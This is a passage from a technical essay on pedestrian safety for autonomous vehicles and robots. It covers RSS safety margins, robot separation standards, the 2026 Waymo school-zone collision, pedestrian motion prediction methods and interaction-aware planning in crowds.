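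The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction over time. Whenever the gap shrinks to d_min, the rear car must make the *proper response*, which is to start braking within ρ and keep braking until the gap is adequate again or the car has stopped. The gap was just sufficient for the worst case when the response began, so there is no collision before the response ends, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to d_min. The car can treat each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to verify that the lengthwise part of RSS rules out collisions.

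The formula does not use the front driver's intentions, but it does assume that the driver will brake no harder than b_max, which is less than the hardest the car could brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the driver brakes harder than this, the proof no longer holds and there may be an accident. If b_max were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

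The rules for pedestrians make more assumptions. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, RSS treats a standing person as free to set off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give her a response time of half a second and let her accelerate and brake at 2 m/s². She covers 25 cm while speeding up and 25 cm while stopping, so the car has to stay out of a circle of radius 50 cm around her. (For someone running at 10 km/h they give about 15 m, though the same arithmetic produces only about 5 m.)

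With these figures, the woman at the kerb does not limit the car's speed, because its path is 1.5 m from her. The simple street formula capped the speed at 40 km/h because it allows for the possibility that she keeps walking, whereas the RSS example assumes that she notices the danger within half a second and stops.

Where vehicles have priority, the car may also assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red pedestrian light will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. But right of way is "given, not taken", so the car must brake if she steps out while there is still room to stop. If there isn't room, under RSS the car is not responsible.

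RSS even includes a small motion forecast. Once someone has failed to respond properly, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the other party will keep its current acceleration, or stop if it is already braking. So a system with safety margins still benefits from prediction, even if its basic guarantee doesn't depend on it.

### Robots that stop before contact

Indoor mobile robots have no lanes or right-of-way rules, so their designers can assume less. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) ask how much a robot must know about others' goals and constraints to avoid being at fault for a collision. They answer with a series of proven guarantees, each with its own assumptions.

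*Passive safety* means that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. The stricter limit for the car was an example of this. It requires only a top speed V for whatever might approach. The robot must keep this distance from every obstacle:

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far a person can walk towards it while it brakes. The rest covers one cycle of the robot's control software, of length ε, during which the robot might still be accelerating at its maximum rate A and the person might still be approaching.

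For a slow indoor robot with v = 1 m/s, b = A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s, the distance is 0.6 m from a wall (V = 0) and 2.25 m from a person who might walk at 1.5 m/s. Almost all of the increase comes from the second term, so better brakes would help this robot much more than faster software.

A robot can be passively safe and still cause an accident by stopping where someone cannot avoid it, for example just round a corner from a man pushing a heavy trolley. *Passive friendly safety* therefore also leaves people room to stop. If they take up to τ seconds to react and can brake at b_o or harder, the robot must add τV + V²/(2b_o) to its distance. With τ = 0.5 s and b_o = 2 m/s², this adds 1.3 m. The designer must now make assumptions about people's reactions. A man looking at his phone may take longer than half a second to react, in which case he could walk into the robot after it has stopped.

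Mitsch and colleagues also prove that a robot can reach its destination, but this proof needs more than a limit on top speed. In one of their models, a robot has to cross the path of a moving obstacle, which could block the robot forever by stopping in the junction. To prove that the robot can get across, they had to assume that the obstacle never drops below some minimum speed. The robot could avoid moving into people with hardly any assumptions about them, but it could make progress only if they behaved reasonably. Robots that stop altogether in crowds meet the safety requirement without making progress.

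Factories have used margins of this kind for years. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that work near people, includes a method called speed and separation monitoring, and ISO 10218-2:2025, the revised standard for industrial robot installations, has taken it over. The robot must slow or stop before a person gets closer than

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed towards her, T_r the time the system takes to respond, T_s the time the robot takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while stopping. C is an allowance for measurement errors and for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects her. If the system does not measure her speed, the designer has to assume that she is coming straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s. For an arm moving at 1 m/s, with T_r = 0.1 s, T_s = 0.4 s, B = 0.2 m and C = 0.2 m, the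 distance is 1.3 m. It is the same whether she is walking over to the robot or standing with her back to it.

All of these methods are harder to apply to humanoid robots, which need power to stay upright. Stopping an arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, but a two-legged robot that cuts its power will fall, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively. Without a settled standard, a cautious designer could count the area the robot might fall into as part of its stopping distance. For a robot 1.7 m tall, this more than doubles the separation in the factory example.

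### Is a reasonable bound already a model of people?

These margins all rely on assumptions about people, so a critic can object that they do model intentions, only badly. The 1.5 m/s figure is one such assumption, since people can move much faster. The assumption that a pedestrian who sets off will stop within 50 cm comes from a simple reaction model. Assuming that someone will wait at a red light means guessing her intention from the traffic rules without looking at her.

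*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates parts of RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, argues that RSS has to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and that where the line falls depends on what a society accepts. The line can also depend on the junction. The assumption that people on the pavement will wait for cars with priority would be fairly good at the Munich intersection but poor at the ones in Leeds and Athens.

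A bound on how fast people move, even a rough one, doesn't require the car to read anyone's intentions correctly. One figure covers everybody of a given kind, so engineers can publish it, and anyone who doubts it can measure how fast people move. The bound also fails less often. A forecast that is right nineteen times in twenty still goes wrong on ordinary behaviour, whereas a limit of 3 m/s on an adult stepping off the kerb goes wrong only when someone sprints. If the figure is too cautious, the journey takes longer.

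This seems right for limits on movement, even though choosing the limit takes judgement. A designer may want a higher limit for children than for adults. The car must then recognise a child, but it doesn't have to work out what she is thinking. The reply fails for assumptions that people will obey a rule or notice a car, because plenty of ordinary pedestrians do neither. Those assumptions are predictions, and calling them reasonable doesn't make them more likely to come true. They may still be fair grounds for assigning blame.

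A designer should therefore list the two kinds separately. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, can help. For a set of common traffic situations, it lists the properties of other road users that any safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car in front may brake, how fast a pedestrian may move, or how long someone may take to respond. It doesn't prescribe the values, so two companies could both follow it even if one assumed that pedestrians respond within half a second and the other that they never respond. But an assessor could ask each company for the value it assumed and the evidence behind it.

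### A child whom the car could not see

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). Five vehicles were queueing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The car braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

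An SUV hid the pedestrian's movements, so nobody could have inferred her intention from them. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

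If these figures are right, the car reacted well, which leaves the question of whether it should have been going more slowly. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount in every metre. A car that started braking at √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph, would therefore have stopped in the distance this car took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes act. So with the same response time and braking, and with the girl appearing at the same distance ahead, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

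The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but according to the NTSB the car was only about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15-mph zone. Waymo's comparison with a human driver covers what happens after the girl appears, not how fast the car approached. Simulated drivers are a useful standard only if they also approach as a careful person would.

RSS requires the car to allow for a hidden person behind every obstruction, moving at any reasonable speed, and to slow down accordingly. But for a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that she will not run out. On that assumption, it could have passed the queue at 17 mph or faster without being responsible for the collision. They do allow the limits to vary by place, so a regulator could require a car near a school to expect running children.

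Such a rule would require very low speeds. Suppose there is 1.5 m between the queue and the car's path, and a child may run out at 3 m/s. Under the street formula, the car could then go no faster than 12 km/h (about 7 mph), even with full braking. Cars could keep to that speed outside a school for half an hour each morning, but hardly beside every line of waiting traffic in a city. The designer therefore has to predict where children are likely to be hidden and apply the rule there, which doesn't require inferring anyone's state of mind. The school, the time of day and the queue of parents' cars are all evidence for that prediction, and the car had most of this evidence before the girl appeared.

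According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, will consider a similar question in its investigation: whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with children about. In that document, dated five days after the collision, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the later account based on video describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects how restrictive a rule would be, because double-parked cars outside a school are already a warning sign, while queues at stop signs are common.

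The safety board had not determined a probable cause as of March. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentioned both investigations in late November but reported no findings. The regulator has also asked Waymo how its cars detect school zones and groups of children, but the public copy of the company's reply omits the answers.

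## Predict what people will do next

A car that relies on margins alone treats everyone near a kerb the same. It can't slow down early for someone about to step out, or stop waiting for someone who has no plans to move. It needs a forecast to do either, and the designer has to choose whether that forecast represents only how a person is moving or also what she is trying to do.

### Assume that people keep walking

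The simplest forecast is that people will carry on as they are. A *constant-velocity model* takes someone's last two recorded positions and repeats the step between them:

position after n steps = latest position + n × (latest position − previous position)

The model predicts that the woman at the kerb will stay there for ever if she is standing still, and that she will walk into the road if she is moving towards it, even if a bus is coming. So it gives no warning before someone who is standing still starts to cross, and it raises false alarms about people who are about to stop.

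This crude method was hard to beat. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested it against neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, including university campuses and pedestrian streets. Each method used 3.2 seconds of a person's walk to forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The *average displacement error*, which is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the forecast, was 0.39 m for constant velocity, and 0.44 and 0.45 m for the two best networks that also gave a single forecast.

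Other networks predict many possible paths, and researchers score only the one out of 20 that comes closest to the path the person took. Schöller and colleagues gave the constant-velocity model 20 guesses too, by randomly varying the walking direction. Its average error fell to 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN, the best of these networks. Social GAN was more accurate in three of the five scenes, but its errors in the other two raised its average above the constant-velocity model's.

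This is partly because the networks had learned how people move in particular places. Two basic networks trained on other scenes did very badly at a hotel, where most people walked at right angles to the main direction in those scenes. The networks also barely used the earlier part of a person's walk. In one scene, the constant-velocity model did worst on someone who suddenly turned sharply, and nothing in that person's earlier movement indicated the turn.

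On open ground, a person with a destination mostly walks straight towards it, so knowing her goal adds little to a five-second forecast based on her velocity. Knowing the goal should help more over longer periods and around obstacles. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a predictor that learns where people in a place tend to change course. Its forecasts included the person's final position 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. The comparison is a little unfair, because the predictor could give several possible end points and constant velocity only one.

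Robot designers still use constant-velocity prediction. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies it to anyone walking in a straight line.

### Better forecasts, much the same robot

A more accurate forecast of people's movements is useful only if it improves the robot's behavior. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested this in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, using a self-balancing robot in a 3.6 by 4.5 m room. In some trials, three people walked naturally. In others, one person ignored the robot, or started across the room and then turned back. With 20 sampled paths per person, Social GAN predicted more accurately than a constant-velocity model in all three conditions (an error of 0.26 m against 0.39 m when people walked naturally). But using it did not make the robot significantly safer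 or faster.

The experiment was small, with 20 trials per predictor in the first condition and ten in each of the others, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Trials with lower prediction errors did tend to be safer and quicker, though with a lot of scatter. Poddar and colleagues suspect that even the better forecasts, which were often out by nearly a metre, were too inaccurate to help in such a tight space.

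*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger follow-up with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of blocks around the edge of a 3.5 m square while a robot crossed back and forth between them. The study compared five versions of the robot: one ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, one assumed they would keep moving at a constant velocity, one predicted their movement with a recent neural network, and one assumed they would share the work of avoiding collisions.

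The constant-velocity predictor had the lowest average error at both sites (1.15 and 0.93 m), but lower error went with slightly lower joint productivity. The robot that ignored people reached more of its own goals than any other version, presumably because it never gave way and people walked round it. This was easy because the robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s. But people found the robot that used the neural network less uncomfortable to work beside than the one that ignored them.

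Stratton and colleagues measured productivity, smoothness and comfort, but not safety. Their findings don't imply that a car can do without forecasts, because people can't walk around a car moving at 10 m/s.

### Why average error says little about safety

Suppose 100 people are standing at kerbs. Over the next 4.8 seconds, 95 of them stay where they are and five immediately step out and walk at 1.5 m/s. A prediction that everyone will stay put is exactly right for 95 people and wrong by an average of 3.6 m for the other five, so its overall average error is 0.18 m. A second prediction includes all five crossings but gets everyone's position wrong by 25 cm. Its average error is larger, but it is the only one of the two that is useful to a driver.

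Traffic recordings are full of easy cases like the 95, so a predictor's average error mostly reflects how well it handles those. The average also ignores direction. An error of half a metre along the pavement hardly matters, but the same error towards or away from the road can place someone on the kerb when she is in the road. Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same average error differed widely in how far they misjudged people's speed. A robot that underestimates someone's walking speed may decide that it has time to pass in front of her. Scoring the best of 20 guesses is also a problem, because a car can't know in advance which guess will be best.

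All of these measures compare a forecast with a recording. In a closed-loop test, by contrast, the software drives, its choices take effect, and the other road users respond. In many published tests, the software drives but the other road users only repeat recorded movements.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports all three kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Its rule-based planner predicts that everyone else will keep moving at constant velocity. It then combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to get 15 candidate paths for the car, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one that scores best on traffic rules, progress and comfort. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard. The scores below run from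 0 to 100.

| Planner | Match with the human driver's recorded path | Driving, others replayed | Driving, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that sees only the route and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Best-driving learned planner from earlier work | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Rules with constant-velocity forecasts | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The network in the first row matched human drivers better than the earlier learned planners did, without any information about other road users. So a planner can do very well on this measure without taking other road users into account. A hybrid that used the rules for the next two seconds and a network for the rest won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

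This is good evidence that simple forecasts are enough for a lot of ordinary driving if the planner updates them constantly, but weaker evidence about interactions. The planner chose its paths by a formula that closely resembled the benchmark's scoring, and the simulator gave it everyone's exact position. The cars that reacted only followed their lane and kept their distance from the car in front. None of them could wrongly believe that the tested car was about to stop, so the benchmark could not reward a planner for modelling beliefs.

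Later work has looked for harder scenes. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, searched the nuPlan recordings for moments when two road users were due at the same point at nearly the same time. For each pair whose paths met, they calculated

min over time of | d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂ |

where d is each one's distance from the meeting point and v its speed. A small value means that somebody probably had to give way. They then paired several neural predictors with two planners. Higher accuracy did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases a network with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as the full version or better. It also mattered whether successive forecasts agreed with each other. If a forecast flips between "crossing" and "waiting" several times a second, a car that follows it will keep braking and letting go. The other road users replayed their recordings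 here, so the test could not show whether a predictor helped the car to negotiate with them.

Researchers often score the path that a planner proposes for its own car by its distance from the path a human driver took. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the correlation between this distance and driving performance was weak (−0.36) and not significant. The number of planners was small, but among eight of them, a score that checks the proposed path for things like collisions and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with driving performance. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), one driving model's plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m) than in completed runs (2.0 m).

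*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) reports that in rare scenes, distance from the human path is still somewhat useful for comparing plans from the same planner, but much less useful for comparing different planners. Errors over five seconds indicated danger better than errors over three, because many bad decisions become apparent only once the car has committed itself, for example by entering a junction. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners at simulated road works. Their closed-loop scores were too close to show which was better, but the tests showed a trade-off between progress and safety. A replay can't show this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

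*Measuring What Matters* (2025) points out that the simple measures are often good enough on a quiet motorway. For town streets, a designer should ask how often the predictor misses people who step into the road, how early it identifies the others, and how the car responds to the prediction.

### Work back from movement to a goal

To catch someone before she steps out, a predictor needs something besides her velocity. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the standard way to infer a goal. It starts with a model of how people choose actions. Someone with a given goal usually does what serves it best, but not always:

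P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β sets how consistently people choose well. If β is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and if it is very large, people always take the best action.

Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The machine raises the probability of goals that made the person's observed action likely and lowers the probability of the others. To predict what she will do next, it works out what she would do under each goal and weights those predictions by the goals' probabilities.

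Baker and colleagues compared this with human judgement by showing 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused occasionally so that viewers could rate how likely each goal was. In one maze, the dot went round a wall. When the wall was solid, viewers thought two of the goals about equally likely at that point. When the wall had a gap that led more directly to one of those two, they rated that goal less likely, since a dot heading there would have used the gap. The model also rated that goal less likely. The version of the model that best fitted people's ratings allowed the dot to change its goal on the way.

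The woman at the kerb provides a simpler case. Go back a few seconds, to when she was still walking up to the road. Suppose that 30% of the people who approach the kerb here cross ahead of the car, and the rest wait. She slows down. If she means to cross, slowing costs her about a second, and with β at 1.73 per second her two options have these weights:

- keep her pace: exp(0) = 1
- slow down: exp(−1.73) = 0.18

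So someone who means to cross slows with probability 0.18/1.18, or 0.15. Suppose that people who mean to wait slow at this point 60% of the time, while the others stop abruptly or slowed down further back. The chance that she is going to cross is then

(0.3 × 0.15) / (0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.465 ≈ 0.10

The probability fell from 0.30 to 0.10 when she slowed down. A constant-velocity model would use only her lower speed and predict that she reaches the road a little later.

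The 0.15 is hard to defend for a place like the Leeds intersection. The counts there imply that roughly 60% of the pedestrians who never stopped did slow down, though some of them may have been letting a car go by first. If people who mean to cross slow as often as people who mean to wait, slowing doesn't help predict who will cross, and the probability stays at 0.30. Thirty of every hundred people who slow would then step out, while the car's model would predict only ten.

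Repeated updates make this worse. A car may observe the woman ten times a second, and each observation that she is still slowing multiplies the odds of crossing by 0.15/0.6, or a quarter. After five observations, or half a second, the estimated chance that she will cross has fallen from 30% to 0.04%. This near certainty that she will wait comes from one wrong number and from treating the observations as independent. They should count as roughly one observation, because someone who is slowing down now will nearly always still be slowing a tenth of a second later.

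Designers often have to choose such numbers by hand. In *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues reduce a pedestrian's state of mind to whether she means to go before the car. The car can't observe this directly, so it estimates it from her position and speed. In their model, the chance that a pedestrian who means to go first still means to a moment later is 90% if she is reckless and the gap is large, and 14% if she is cautious and the gap is small. They say that psychological experiments could supply more precise values. They tried the method in simulation and on a real car, but a designer who adopts it elsewhere should first measure what people do there.

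### Notice when the model has stopped working

No set of likelihoods will suit everybody, so it would help if the robot could tell when its model doesn't fit the person in front of it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by treating β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behaviour, instead of how rational she is. A woman who swerves round a puddle that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, but the model can't explain the swerve.

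The robot considers several values of β and updates the probability of each after every movement the person makes. Suppose it has just two versions of the model for a man walking to a known door. In the confident version, he continues straight on with probability 0.9 and veers left or right with probability 0.05 each. In the version where β is zero, all three directions have probability one third. The robot starts by giving the two versions equal probability. If he veers left twice, the odds on the confident version fall to (0.05/0.333)², or about 1 in 44, and the forecast for his next step becomes almost even between the three directions. Each step straight on then multiplies the odds by 2.7, so after four of them the confident version is again the more likely one and the forecast narrows.

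Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying through the same room. They compared the adaptive method with one that always relied on its model and one that hardly ever did. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal that was in the drone's model. When people walked round spilt coffee that was not in the model, the adaptive drone nearly always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which came closer to the person. When people headed for a goal that was not in the model, the three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. The people could not react to the drone because their walks were recorded beforehand, and the drone flew at no more than 0.25 m/s.

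Running this for several people at once used to be slow. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate thousands of possible walking paths in parallel on a graphics processor. They can update the forecast about 125 times a second for one person and 11 times a second for five. But their robot had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people's behavior not fitting the model.

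It was also too cautious at first, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. To get it moving, Lu and colleagues changed the model to exclude high speeds for anyone standing still. That may be acceptable in a room with a slow robot, but at a kerb it would exclude the most important case, a standing person who suddenly runs.

As β falls, the forecast spreads towards the bounds on where a person could be, but the probabilities near the edge stay tiny. The woman needs one second at 1.5 m/s to reach the car's path. If the model advances in steps of a tenth of a second and picks one of eight directions at random each time, she gets there in that second only if all ten steps point at the road, which has a probability of about one in a billion. Fisac and colleagues let their drone accept a 1% risk of collision, so a planner like theirs would ignore the possibility that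 she walks into the road, even though the forecast used no information about what she will do.

For this reason, the software should keep the bounds as a separate limit that no forecast can relax, and use the forecast to choose a speed within them. For the woman at the kerb, the car could keep to the full-braking limit of 40 km/h if she will probably wait, and slow to the gentle-braking limit of 20 km/h if she seems likely to cross or if β has fallen. If the car misjudges her intention, it brakes hard when it could have braked gently, or loses a few seconds, but her safety doesn't depend on the forecast.

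### What movement leaves out

A person's position and speed don't show what she has noticed. In their experiments, Baker and colleagues modelled people as seeing everything relevant around them, which is reasonable for a dot in a maze. When someone is reading her phone at the kerb, the machine has to estimate what she is paying attention to and account for how that changes the options she is choosing between. It usually estimates this from the direction of her head, which cameras can measure from further away than the direction of her eyes.

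Researchers at NC State's Intelligent Cognitive Ergonomics Lab studied how drivers use such cues. In *Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes*, they asked 75 people to watch videos of encounters from the driver's seat, say whenever they changed their mind about whether a pedestrian would cross in front of the car, and explain why. In one video, a child is standing between two lanes. One viewer is unsure at first. After five seconds she expects him not to cross, because he has been looking the other way and his feet point in that direction. Two seconds later she expects him to cross, because he is moving back and forth and someone in the car ahead might be calling him. He then runs to the other side and never enters the car's path.

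The viewer changed her estimate three times in nine seconds, mostly because of evidence that a record of the child's position would not include. According to the lab, automatic predictors still do worse when people suddenly change what they are doing, and when the prediction is for two to six seconds ahead. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 20 to 60 m in that time, so this is roughly the range in which a forecast could let it slow down gently.

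Hand signals are even harder, and Hsu and colleagues left them out of their model because subtle gestures are difficult to sense. The usual method is to locate a person's joints in each camera image and train a network to classify how the joints move. This works only for gestures the designer thought to include, and a raised palm can mean "stop", "thank you" or "hello" to someone across the road.

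With an officer or a road worker, the machine also has to judge whether the person has authority to direct traffic. Motion forecasting treats an officer standing in the middle of a junction as a stationary obstacle, and inferring his goal helps little because he isn't trying to get anywhere. But his signals override the traffic lights, while the same gestures from a passer-by don't. Bayes' rule shows why the gesture alone isn't enough. Suppose that one in a thousand people near the road is directing traffic, and that a classifier recognises 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 9% of the people it flags will be directing traffic. If the person is also wearing a high-visibility jacket and standing among cones, raising the prior chance to one in two, the figure rises to 99%.

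Vision-language models, trained on images and text together, are a promising way to bring in this kind of context. An engineer can give one a few camera frames and ask who is directing traffic and what that person wants the car to do, without listing every uniform and gesture beforehand. But the car may not act on the answer even when it is correct, and the answer has to arrive in time. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 10 m during a one-second delay.

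For any of these methods, the designer needs to know how often the system misses a real signal and how often it reports one that nobody gave, both measured on video from the streets where the car will drive. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors, and a system that never reported a signal would score very well on it, since most people near a road aren't giving any.

The car can also treat "stop" and "go" differently. It can obey a "stop" from almost anyone, because stopping by mistake usually causes only a short delay. Before obeying a "go", it needs better evidence that the person has authority, and even then the signal establishes only whose turn it is. The car should still check that its path is clear and keep its safety margins, since the officer may not have seen a cyclist coming up on the other side. Stopping can do harm too, though, for instance when the officer is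 trying to wave the car out of the way of an ambulance.

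## Plan for people who are reacting to the machine

In most driving and robot software, a predictor forecasts where everyone will be over the next few seconds, then a planner looks for a path that avoids those places. This works on a quiet street, where there is nearly always a path that doesn't require anyone else to move. In dense traffic there may be no such path, and people get through only by making room for one another. The forecast can't include the room people would make for the machine, because it is made before the machine has chosen its path.

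### Why robots freeze in crowds

Suppose four people are walking side by side down a corridor towards a robot, with gaps of 60 cm between them. The robot is 50 cm wide and must keep 15 cm clear on each side, so it needs 80 cm. If it predicts that all four will walk straight on, it finds no gap wide enough and stops or backs away. But it would fit if the two people in the middle each moved 10 cm away from the other, as people routinely do for each other.

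Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the *freezing robot problem*. Once a robot's surroundings are complex enough, its planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause argue that this happens because the robot forecasts what people would do if it weren't there, and that uncertainty has little to do with it. Uncertainty seems a natural explanation because, two seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a wide area, and a few such areas fill the room. But the robot in the corridor would still freeze if its forecast were accurate to the centimetre. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise argues that a robot that knew everyone's path exactly, but expected no cooperation, would still choose a highly evasive manoeuvre.

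Their remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

Each p on the right is a forecast for one party alone. The factor ψ is close to 1 when everyone stays well apart and drops when any two come too close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the first step of its own path in that set, and repeats the calculation.

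Take a robot and a man meeting head-on. Considered alone, the robot would go straight with probability 0.9 and the man with probability 0.8, and otherwise each would step to its own left. If ψ rules out both going straight, three possibilities remain:

- robot straight, man steps aside: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- robot steps aside, man straight: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- both step aside: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

These add up to 0.28, so the chance that the man steps aside is now 0.20/0.28, or 71%, compared with 20% before, and the robot keeps going straight. This gets it through crowds, but it is a little worrying because the forecast changed without any new evidence about the man. The change came from strongly weighting the robot's own path towards going straight, and a stronger weighting would make the predicted chance that he steps aside even higher.

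### Five planners in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested whether expecting cooperation works with real people. For about three months, they sent a robot back and forth through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. It had to cover 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain at up to 0.3 m/s. Ceiling cameras tracked the customers, who received no instructions, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot. At first hardly anyone noticed it in a crowd, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

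They completed 488 runs with five ways of controlling the robot. An operator walked nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither the robot nor the person was doing anything to avoid a collision. Runs the operator stopped for this reason counted as unsafe.

| How the robot was controlled | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of each person's goal and path, with no cooperation | 80 of 126 (63%) |
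| Joint forecast, one assumed goal per person | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Joint forecast, several possible goals per person | 21 of 108 (19%) |
| Straight ahead, slowing or stopping for anyone in the way | None, by design |
| Human with a remote control | None, by design |

Expecting cooperation made far more difference than inferring goals. Unsafe runs fell from 28% to 19% when several possible goals were added to the joint forecast, but that difference could easily be chance. The planner that expected no cooperation did so badly partly because it kept trying to send the robot around the crowd, close to the walls, and the robot didn't steer accurately enough for that.

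The fourth row matters most for safety, though. That robot forecast people's movements only half a second ahead, the time it needed to stop, and it was always safe. But above about 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out, while the robot with the best joint forecast got through most crowds nearly as fast as a human operator could steer it. So the cooperation model improved safety only compared with a robot that tried to find a way through without one. Even with the model, the operator had to intervene in one run in five, at a speed where a collision would have been a bump.

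A robot can also avoid some freezing by staying out of such crowds. The method in *Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians are likely to box the robot in and steers it away from the area where that would happen, without assuming that anyone will cooperate. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. Above some density, a robot that can't count on cooperation will occasionally get stuck.

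### Change what people do

Once a planner can predict how people will respond to the machine, it can choose its movements for the response they will produce. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a car that does this. It assumes that a human driver picks whatever serves her own interests best, given what the car does, and it plans in two steps:

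1. For each plan the car could follow, work out the driver's best reply.
2. Choose the plan that gives the best result for the car once she has replied.

The researchers represented her interests as a *reward function*, which scores each way of driving, and estimated it from recordings of how people drive. Some of the car's behaviour looks like signalling, although they did not program any signals. The car merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first.

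In a later version by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a car that can't tell whether a driver is attentive or aggressive can inch forward and watch what she does. In their tests, this revealed more than observing alone. The paper describes the older approach, which treats other cars as moving obstacles, as physically safe but defensive and hard for others to read, so the new method mainly offered efficiency.

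The car's safety now depends on other drivers responding, and they may not. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and pulls into a lane 8 m ahead of a driver doing 13 m/s. The gap closes at 3 m/s. If she begins to brake at 2 m/s² after one second, the gap shrinks by 5.25 m before their speeds match. If she is looking at her phone and doesn't brake, she hits the car after 2.7 seconds.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the driver model from the 2016 car and compared it with recordings of real motorway traffic. Its reward function favoured keeping a preferred speed, keeping to a lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. In their first check, the model chose the same manoeuvre as the human driver, such as changing lanes or following the car in front, in only 40% of its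 predictions.

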